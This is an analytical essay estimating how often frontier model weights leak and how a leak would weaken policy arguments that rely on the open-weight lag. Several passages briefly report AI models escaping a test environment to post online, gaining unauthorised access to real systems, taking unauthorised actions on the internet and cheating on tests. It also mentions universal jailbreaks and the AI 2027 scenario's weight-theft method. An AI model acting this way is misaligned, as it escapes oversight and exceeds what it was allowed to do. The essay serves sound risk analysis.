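At the central rate and a five-month lag, leaks shorten defenders' head start by an average of four days. In about 95 cases out of 100, defenders would have the full five months. In the other five, they would lose about half of it on average, and sometimes nearly all. A plan that works with 4.9 months may fail completely if an early leak leaves only two weeks.

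The three-year figures are much higher because three years contain about seven successive five-month lags, each with its own chance of a leak. Treating a leak as unlikely is reasonable when planning the release of one model, but not when designing a policy that depends on every leading model staying closed until 2030.

The central three-year figure is probably a little high. It uses a single value of $r$, although the record is compatible with a wide range, including rates close to zero. The same convention that adds half an event also gives a weight to each possible rate. Averaging over all of them, the chance of a leak within $t$ years is

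$$1-\sqrt{\frac{3.75}{3.75+t}},$$

which is still 5% for five months but only 25% for three years.

These figures also cover all the leading developers together. Sometimes only one company has a dangerous capability, as Anthropic did for the first weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. If three companies are equally likely to suffer a leak, the central estimate of a given company's chance of one within five months is just under 2%.

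### What the record implies about employees

The central rate can be checked against the number of people who work with the weights. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, assumed that about 1,000 employees at a leading US company could interact with model weights in their daily research at the end of 2024. With three such companies, a rate of 0.13 leaks a year means that each employee has a yearly chance of about

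$$\frac{0.13}{3000}\approx\frac{1}{22{,}500}$$

of publishing a leading model. Even the upper bound works out at only one in 3,750.

These are very low probabilities. If each of the 3,000 had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights each year, there would be three leaks a year on average, and 3.75 years without one would be almost impossible. Either employees of frontier developers are much less willing to leak than that, or far fewer than 1,000 people per company can copy the file, and probably both are true. The employees are well paid, often own shares in the company, and would be among a limited number of suspects. Researchers can also use a model without being able to download it.

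The calculation also suggests why the Mistral leak happened at a customer, whose employee had less to lose if the model became public.

### Whether the count of zero is right

The estimate depends on how many past leaks are counted. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had already leaked irreversibly. It was presumably referring to LLaMA and the Mistral model. Under the same half-event convention, counting one leak would raise the central rate to 0.4 a year and the chance of a leak within five months to 15%. Counting two would raise the rate to 0.67 a year and the chance to 24%.

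Zero is the better count for estimating the head start. The leaked LLaMA and Mistral models were both well behind the best closed ones, so the leaks did not give uncontrolled users a capability that had only just appeared. A wider count would be right for estimating how often files that a developer shares with outsiders leak. If Anthropic or OpenAI began giving many customers copies of their leading models, the LLaMA and Mistral leaks would become much more relevant to those two companies.

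RAND's count also shows how fragile the central estimate is, since a single confirmed leak of a leading model would triple it. The supposed Anthropic checkpoint called Numbat would count if someone confirmed it, but nobody is known to have done so.

Undetected thefts are a much smaller problem for this estimate than they might seem. Thieves could have taken several leading models since 2023 without changing $r$, as long as they kept the weights private. A public leak is hard to miss, because people must be able to find the file to use it, and within days they would be testing it and arguing about its origin. The count of public leaks is therefore fairly reliable, even though the count of thefts is not.

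If private thefts become more common, some of the stolen weights may end up in public. Suppose there were an extra 0.5 private thefts a year. Capable thieves have good reasons not to publish, so suppose also that only one in ten of these thefts led to publication before open-weight models caught up. That would add 0.05 to $r$ and raise the central five-month chance from 5% to about 7%.

### Why the rate probably isn't constant

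The quiet record from 2023 and 2024 may be a poor guide to 2027, because leading models were less useful to an attacker then and attackers did not have AI agents to help them. If only the two years to December 2026 count as evidence, the central rate rises to 0.25 a year and the upper bound to 1.5. The chance of a leak within five months rises to 10%, with an upper bound of 46%. These figures rise only because a shorter period without a leak is weaker evidence that leaks are rare.

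The rate could also change. If it stayed at 0.13 leaks a year, the chance of at least one leak over three years would be 33%. If it started at 0.13 and doubled each year, the chance would be 61%, and if it halved each year, the chance would be 21%.

Developers are taking espionage more seriously. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes hiring by OpenAI and Anthropic, including from the CIA in OpenAI's case. It quotes the chief executive of Strider, who said that spies target large technology companies "in the same way" as countries. Such hires should help most against state thieves, who would probably keep stolen weights private. They reduce public leaks less directly, for example by improving staff vetting.

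On the other hand, models might create a new way for weights to leak. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a separate incident the day before, in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped from its isolated test environment and posted to GitHub. The incident is not known to have involved weights. But posting to a public website from inside a developer's systems is one of the steps a model would need to take to publish its own weights, and the record from 2023 contains almost no information about how likely a model is to do that.

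The rate and the lag are also connected. If a short lag makes stolen weights less valuable, as Banerjee argues in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, a longer lag should make theft more attractive. The table's estimate for a twelve-month lag is therefore probably too low, because it uses the same $r$ as the estimate for a five-month lag.

Banerjee sees more value in a model that the public can't yet use. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* likewise considers the theft of internal models the real risk to US national interests. The formula omits this risk because it covers only the time after a model's release. If a developer uses a model internally for two months before release, the central rate adds about a 2% chance that the weights become public before the outside world has had any time to prepare.

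A rate of 0.13 to 0.25 public leaks a year seems the most reasonable estimate for now. At that rate, the chance of a public leak is 5% to 10% within a five-month lag and 33% to 53% over three years. The lower end is based on the full record, and the upper end uses only the recent past. The rate could be higher, but to assume so we would need a reason to think that people who can access the weights are about to become much more willing to publish them.

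### Published forecasts

Few people have published numerical forecasts of weight theft, and most of those forecasts are about something other than an early leak. In May 2026, traders on the play-money site Manifold gave a 41% chance that Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would disclose before 2027 that hackers had stolen a model's weights. The theft of any proprietary model counts, even if the thief never publishes the weights. A leak by an employee counts only if it involved a cyberattack.

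With seven months left, 41% corresponds to a rate of

$$\frac{-\ln(1-0.41)}{7/12}\approx 0.9 \text{ a year}.$$

That rate of 0.9 a year is seven times the central rate for public leaks and slightly above its upper bound. The market also covers private thefts, so its rate could reasonably be higher. But the market had already been open for about two and a half years without a qualifying disclosure, and the chance of that was only about one in ten at 0.9 a year.

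The price is also a weak guide to what informed people believed. One bet of 78 units of play money moved it from 43% to 40%. Two automated traders that explained their bets put the chance at 18% and about 25%. One of them pointed out that an attack had to succeed and take weights, not just code or documents, and that the company had to admit it. That reasoning is sound, and it suggests that even frequent theft could produce few disclosures. By early December no such disclosure was known.

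A narrower forecast concerns the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. By September, 14 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had given a 7% chance that someone would confirm by the end of the year that the models involved had taken OpenAI weights with them. The chance that the models took weights, confirmed or not, could be higher. Even if they did, it might not be a public leak, since OpenAI's models could have moved the weights without anyone outside the company getting a copy.

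Another Metaculus question, the closest to the rate estimated here, is whether the weights of any frontier developer's model will leak or be stolen by the end of 2029. It had only six forecasters in December 2024, too few to rely on heavily. It is also considerably broader, because minor or outdated models and private thefts would count.

An older forecasting question shows how hard it is to predict individual leaks. In May 2022 Meta offered researchers access to OPT-175B, a large language model, on request. On Metaculus, 57 forecasters put the chance that a leak or hack would make the weights public before 2023 at 1%, and no leak had occurred when the question closed. Two months later, LLaMA leaked within about a week of Meta offering it to researchers in much the same way. The 1% may date from when the deadline was near, but it would have been far too low as an estimate of the general risk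 of sharing weights with researchers.

Forecasts of the lag itself are just as uncertain, and matter more for the average head start. A reader's comment on the blog of Sentinel, a forecasting group, quotes its April 2026 forecast for an open model with the capabilities of Mythos. The forecasters' average date was 15 December 2026, 8.3 months after Anthropic's announcement, and their 90% range ran from May 2026 to May 2028. By Anthropic's exploit-building test, such a model, GLM-5.3, arrived after 4.7 months. Ordinary progress by one open-weight developer therefore shortened the head start these forecasters expected by 3.6 months. Leaks would shorten it by an average of four days at the central rate, and by only about three weeks at the upper bound.

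### The theft in *AI 2027*

The best-known prediction of weight theft comes from AI 2027, a scenario that forecasters published in April 2025. Its leading US company, the fictional OpenBrain, withholds from the public a model called Agent-2, which is almost as good as the best human experts at AI research engineering. China's leading developer is about six months behind the best US models, and in February 2027 Chinese intelligence steals Agent-2.

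In the scenario, an insider's credentials give the attackers control of about 25 servers that run the model. They use a hardware flaw to extract encryption keys, wait for or start a routine update, and copy about 4% of the roughly 3-terabyte weights file from each server. Each piece is about 100 gigabytes and leaves the data centre in a couple of minutes, so no single transfer stands out much. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours. An AI system that monitors traffic detects the theft the same morning, too late to prevent it.

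This theft would not count as a leak in the estimate above, because China keeps the weights and uses them to speed up its own research. The public still has no access to Agent-2, and criminals still have to wait for an open-weight model. But the US government and OpenBrain immediately lose their head start over China. Such a theft could therefore happen even if public leaks are rare, and however long open models lag behind closed ones.

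The attackers' reasoning in the scenario is a good reason not to assume a constant rate. They believe they may get only one chance, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security, so they have to decide whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one. An intelligence service in that position might wait for years after it became able to steal weights, so an absence of thefts would not show that security was working. It could then act just when a model had become valuable enough, which is also when the head start would matter most.

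It is harder to judge how much weight the prediction deserves. Its assumption about security has held up well so far. In the scenario, OpenBrain has reached RAND's SL3 by the time of the theft, about where the Financial Times placed OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026. Dean's supporting forecast also drew on an anonymous poll of security professionals at AI security workshops. The poll found "strong consensus" that a state would steal a frontier US model before 2030, which Dean took as a sign that companies were far from being able to stop one. Even if the respondents meant only a 50% chance, that would be a rate of about 0.15 a year from April 2025, slightly above the central rate for public leaks. Dean does not describe how the workshops chose their participants, and people who attend such events probably worry about theft more than most.

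The February date has much less support. It fits the forecast in *AI 2027* of when AI will start to speed up research dramatically, but *AI 2027* says its forecasts become substantially more uncertain after 2026. A later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, also has China stealing Agent-2, but it borrows the fictional company and the model from *AI 2027*, so it adds no independent evidence.

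A real theft of this kind could gain China more than the scenario's six months. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Those figures compare released models, so if the stolen model had been two months from release, the average gap would be nine months.

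## How a possible leak changes arguments that rely on the lag

Arguments that treat the open-weight lag as a protection usually have four premises:

1. The least cautious users depend on weights they control, because the developer of a closed model can refuse their requests or ban them.
2. The best weights they can get trail the frontier.
3. The delay is stable enough to plan on.
4. Defenders and institutions use the delay to prepare.

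If the lag gives defenders time to work on protections, the world is better prepared for a dangerous capability by the time the least cautious users get it. A public leak would give those users frontier weights immediately, and the risk of a leak makes the delay harder to plan on. Users would still depend on weights they control, but those weights would be much better. The harm to defenders would depend on how much of their work they had finished.

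### Who gains from a leak

Even without a leak, the least cautious users are not limited to models whose weights they control. The attackers described in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) used closed Claude models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's refusals on many subjects, for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

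Closed models can be much harder to misuse than open ones. The nonprofit SaferAI gave the open-weight model GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, and it refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking tests. Someone planning an attack therefore has a reason to accept an open-weight model that is a few months behind, and would have a stronger reason to use a leaked frontier model.

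| User | After a public leak | After a private theft by a state |
|---|---|---|
| Capable states | Any of them can use the model | The thief can use it and the others wait |
| Criminal groups | Can run the model on rented hardware | Wait for an open-weight model |
| Hobbyists | Can download the model but may be unable to run it | Wait for an open-weight model |

Faisal reports that OpenAI and Anthropic can't reliably keep out a government's hackers, so defenders could never safely rely on the lag against capable states. Companies in a rival state can also shorten the lag through distillation, without stealing any weights.

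Criminals have the most to gain from a public leak, because they can afford the hardware but would struggle to steal the weights. They also benefit from ordinary open releases. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2 was making it easier for hackers to automate and personalise attacks. Hobbyists would gain less at first, since a large frontier model may not fit on any computer they own.

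### The lag as preparation time

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this limited period, she writes, "we know what bad actors will soon be able to use AI for" and can strengthen society's defences. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues for using this period well instead of trying to permanently prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading.

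Toner's main reason is that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly. A government can keep track of the few computing clusters large enough to train the best model. But if it wants to stop anyone from using AI to attack a power grid, it has to restrict every model good enough for that, and the number of people who can build or run one keeps growing. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until the authorities have to watch everyone with a large plot of land.

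A leak causes the same fall in cost immediately. People who would otherwise have had to train an equivalent model need only download the weights and find hardware to run them. This strengthens Toner's case against relying on permanent restriction, but it also makes the buffer less dependable.

However, a leak can't remove the part of the buffer that comes before the model exists, when people can already work on defences. In Toner's account, the buffer starts when people can clearly see a capability coming, so better forecasting makes it longer. Toner thought the buffer for one biological risk had already begun, because OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. But Z.ai's surprise at GLM-5.3's cyber skills suggests that forecasts can miss a capability.

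Much of the work also doesn't require access to the best AI. Toner's examples include training the operators of critical infrastructure, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring. Toner calls them a sketch, not expert recommendations, but most would still be useful after a leak. For example, a hospital that replaces an insecure system before the model leaks is still safer afterward.

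When the lag is short, a leak can't shorten it by much. If open-weight models are four months behind, defenders lose at most four months. For most models, this is a good reason not to worry much about a leak. For a model with a new and dangerous skill, however, when the leak happens matters more than how many months defenders lose, because few repairs are complete in the first weeks. The 2026 head start for Claude Mythos Preview was barely long enough for one round of private repair.

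It is also true that leaks hardly change the average head start, which at the central estimate falls by four days. That average is the right figure for deciding whether the lag is worth having. Someone planning a defensive project needs to know the chance of finishing in time. If the project takes $m$ years, the lag is $L$ and leaks happen at a rate of $r$ per year, this chance is

$$P(L>m)\,e^{-rm}.$$

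Suppose the lag is equally likely to be anywhere between four and seven months, the range AISI found for cyber skills. The table uses leak rates of 0.13 a year, the central estimate, and 0.8 a year, the upper bound.

| Length of project | Chance of finishing with no leaks | At the central rate | At the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100% | 97% | 82% |
| 5 months | 67% | 63% | 48% |
| 6 months | 33% | 31% | 22% |

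At the central rate, the project's length matters far more than the risk of a leak. Cutting it from five months to three raises the chance of success from 63% to 97%, whereas preventing all leaks would raise it only to 67%. At the upper bound, leaks are a serious problem too, but shortening the project still helps more than preventing them.

### The lag as a limit on reckless operators

Some people let AI agents work for long periods with broad permissions and little supervision. Developers of closed models can suspend these users' accounts, so one argument holds that the most reckless users end up with open-weight agents. Those agents are less capable, which limits the damage they can do.

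The limit may be somewhat stronger for agents than the usual lag suggests, although this rests on the weaker part of AISI's evidence. GLM-5.2 was further behind on long simulated attacks than on narrow cyber tasks, and an unsupervised agent depends heavily on being able to sustain a long task.

But less capable agents don't necessarily behave better. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 violating instructions in its tests. Open-weight agents are also cheaper to run in large numbers. For tasks that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both always solved, AISI put the average cost at $6.12 with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Opus 4.6, based on the developers' advertised prices. At those prices, the same budget would cover about two and a half times as many tasks with GLM-5.2, though actual costs may vary.

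The worst accidents don't necessarily come from the most reckless people. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. In a separate test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, but they were professionals using closed models, so the open-weight lag doesn't limit accidents of this kind.

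A public leak would do more lasting damage to this argument than to the argument about preparation. Defenders would keep the repairs they had already made, but the limit on reckless operators would disappear once they had a frontier model. The developer would also lose the ability to cut off access. It can do this when a closed agent starts attacking other people's computers, even if the operator is asleep or doesn't care, but only the operator or the company hosting the model can shut off a leaked copy.

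Most careless operators probably wouldn't use a leaked model. A business that gives an agent too many permissions usually still wants technical support and a legal licence, and open-weight models are nearly as good as a leaked one. The more worrying case is an enthusiast who wants to see what the strongest available model will do unsupervised. High hardware costs would limit the number of such people, but some would remain.

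If a state stole the model and kept it private, this limit would still apply to everyone else. But a government in a hurry could itself use the model recklessly, especially if it used stolen agents to automate attacks it didn't fully supervise.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first, widens access as it learns more about the risks, and can pause if something goes wrong. This works only while the developer controls access. A leak gives everyone access at once, including people the developer never meant to reach.

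How much time defenders lose to a leak depends on how long the developer planned to restrict the model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai used temporary restrictions, while OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting software. If GLM-5.3 had leaked, Z.ai's partners could have lost at most the two weeks before its planned release. If a permanently restricted model leaks, defenders lose the time they would have had before an open-weight model matched it.

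Even with perfect security, developers do not fully control when a capability becomes widely available. Anthropic could decide who used Mythos Preview, but it could not stop Z.ai from publishing a model about as good at building exploits. A leak could also end the period of restricted access early.

Z.ai objects to restricted access for a different reason. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, it argues that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced cyber-defence tools, instead of a few closed-model companies controlling them.

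The possibility of a leak strengthens Z.ai's objection, because the organisations left out of the first stage would face attackers without having prepared. But the developer can help them without publishing the weights, by giving them access to a closed service. Users of the service get no copy of the weights, so admitting many more defenders adds few people who could leak them. More users mean more opportunities for access breaches and distillation, but the developer can at least try to detect and stop these. This suggests widening access to the service quickly while keeping the number of people who can copy the weights very small.

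### Resilience and restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that policymakers should stop relying on restrictions and build resilience, meaning a system's capacity to deal with harm. They want to make harm less likely when a shock occurs, such as the theft of a closed model's weights, and less severe if it happens. They warn that relying on restrictions leaves society brittle if weights leak.

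One proposal is to put the main defences where attackers use AI rather than inside the model. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email often can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the fraud whichever model wrote the message, so they work just as well after a leak. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar proposal. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion, meaning how widely the capability has spread. Adaptation in this sense still reduces harm after a leak has increased diffusion.

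In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say that publicly available capabilities are at most a few months behind the frontier. They conclude that if restriction can delay access by only that much, governments should urgently invest in resilience. Keeping capabilities restricted for longer would require increasingly intrusive rules, such as licences for new models or limits on publishing research.

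Kapoor and Narayanan's best historical example is automated bug-finding. Tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail, have found flaws at a superhuman scale for years. Attackers could download them freely, but so could defenders, who also knew their own systems better. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes in cybersecurity were not smooth. After the internet spread, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. They also expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

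The risk of a leak supports much of this argument, because a defence that fails when one file escapes is fragile, while better email filters do not depend on any company's security. But a restriction that may fail can still be worth having. At the central leak rate, the weights would have about a 95% chance of staying out of public circulation through a five-month lag.

Resilience also takes time to build, and attackers can often move faster. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch that a ransomware group can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for a large organisation to adopt a new tool. They think some modest restrictions, such as testing before release, could give defenders useful extra time.

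Toner is therefore closer to Narayanan and Kapoor than the titles suggest. Toner favours short delays in the spread of dangerous capabilities, and all three want most of the effort to go into defences. They differ more over how much effort to put into preserving the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that restriction draws attention away from stronger defences, and they cautiously support open releases to build resilience. Project Glasswing is a counterexample to that worry, since Anthropic both restricted access and funded repairs. But only about 200 organisations had access by June, so most organisations had to become safer in other ways.

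The value of a few months of restriction depends on the system being protected. A browser developer can find a flaw, fix it and send the fix to most users within that time. A power company that replaces its equipment every 20 years cannot secure it that quickly, so it needs protections that work whatever model an attacker has.

### Why a longer lag is more exposed

The risk of a leak weakens the case for a longer lag. A longer lag gives defenders more time if the weights stay secure, but if they are stolen, it gives the thief more time to act while the model is valuable. It also makes theft more attractive, because the thief would otherwise have to wait longer for an equally good open-weight model.

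Suppose the leak rate is the central estimate of 0.13 a year when the lag is five months, and rises in proportion to the lag. Doubling the lag would then double both the rate and the time at risk, so the chance of a leak during the lag would roughly quadruple, as long as that chance is small.

| Lag | Chance of a leak, constant rate | Average head start, constant rate | Chance of a leak, rising rate | Average head start, rising rate |
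|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5% | 4.9 months | 5% | 4.9 months |
| 12 months | 12% | 11.2 months | 27% | 10.3 months |
| 24 months | 23% | 21.1 months | 72% | 13.5 months |
| 36 months | 33% | 29.7 months | 94% | 11.8 months |

A longer lag increases the incentive to steal model weights. If this raises the rate of leaks enough, a three-year lag gives defenders less time on average than a two-year lag, because leaks take away more time than the extra year adds.

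The exact turning point means little, because nobody knows how the leak rate responds to the lag. A developer with a two-year lead would presumably spend more on security, and many of the thieves it attracted would keep the weights private. But anyone who wants to lengthen the lag, for example by stopping distillation or discouraging open releases, should expect more theft attempts and improve security at the same time.

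### Unreleased models and the larger gap

The usual estimates of the lag start when a developer releases or announces a model, but a thief can take the weights earlier. According to hugobowne's *Claude Mythos Preview*, Anthropic was using an early version of the model internally on 24 February 2026, 42 days before the announcement. If someone had published the weights that day, defenders outside Anthropic would have had no time with the model before the leak. Uncontrolled users would have had a model of roughly that quality 6.1 months before GLM-5.3's weights came out on 28 August, compared with 4.7 months if the leak had come on the day of the announcement.

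An unreleased model can also be far better than anything outsiders have seen. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher on a general capability index than Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 to the public and conceded that it was weaker than Mythos Preview. Someone who stole Mythos Preview would therefore have had a better model than even paying customers could use.

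Anthropic's internal "Model 2", which the company has no plans to release, could widen this gap. Staff use it heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

Estimates of Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 vary widely. thezvi reports that Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general index, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. thezvi thinks that one month is probably too low, and that Anthropic may have built the model for internal tasks instead of general use. Anthropic puts the improvement below the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. It also says in its risk report that its most concrete tests no longer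 capture gains in its models' capabilities, so its own estimate may be off.

If Model 2 is one to six months ahead of the released frontier, and open-weight models are about five months behind that frontier, a thief with Model 2 would be roughly 6 to 11 months ahead of open-weight models. The sum is crude because it adds a lead measured by a model's score to a lag measured between release dates. But it shows why the public lag can understate how much development time a theft would save.

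A state trying to speed up its own AI research would probably rather steal Model 2 than Mythos 5, because Model 2's advantage seems largest in research. A criminal group might find Mythos 5 just as useful, particularly if Model 2 is specialised.

Holding back a dangerous model is often sensible. In August OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. But while a developer uses such a model privately, outside defenders can't prepare with it, and thieves could still steal the weights. The developer could help defenders prepare by giving some of them access to the model, or by using it to find and report flaws in important software.

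### Planning for an uncertain lag

A planner who treats the lag as a range instead of a fixed number would start with work that can be finished in weeks. A software maintainer might repair flaws that attackers can reach from the internet before starting a redesign. A hospital could check that it can restore its records from backups before replacing old equipment. If the lag turns out to be seven months, both still have time for the larger projects.

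Some protections are worth having even if nobody knows how long the lag is. AISI notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and AI-enhanced defences. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of synthetic biology orders and rewards for people who find flaws, including flaws outside technology companies' products. These measures would also help against attackers who use a closed model, an ordinary open-weight model or no AI at all.

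The last part is a plan for the day after a leak. Toner recommends preparing for crisis response and recovery across the whole economy after a major AI-driven cyberattack. A leak would often give some warning before such an attack, because criminals would need time to get the model running. The developer and governments could use that time much better if they had settled a few things in advance:

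- who can confirm that the leaked file is real, and how they reach the developer at any hour
- how the developer will send software maintainers the flaws its model has found but not yet reported, of which Anthropic had 827 confirmed cases in May 2026
- which additional defenders will immediately get access to the closed model, since withholding it from them no longer keeps it from attackers
- which services, such as hospitals and power companies, will get help first, and which of their systems they can disconnect for a time

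A public leak makes it obvious when to use this plan. After a private theft, there may be no public file to find and no law requiring the developer to disclose the theft. The developer's only evidence might be an unusual data transfer or a suspicious login, and waiting for proof could use up most of the remaining head start. It would help to decide beforehand how much evidence is enough to warn defenders, even though some warnings would be false.
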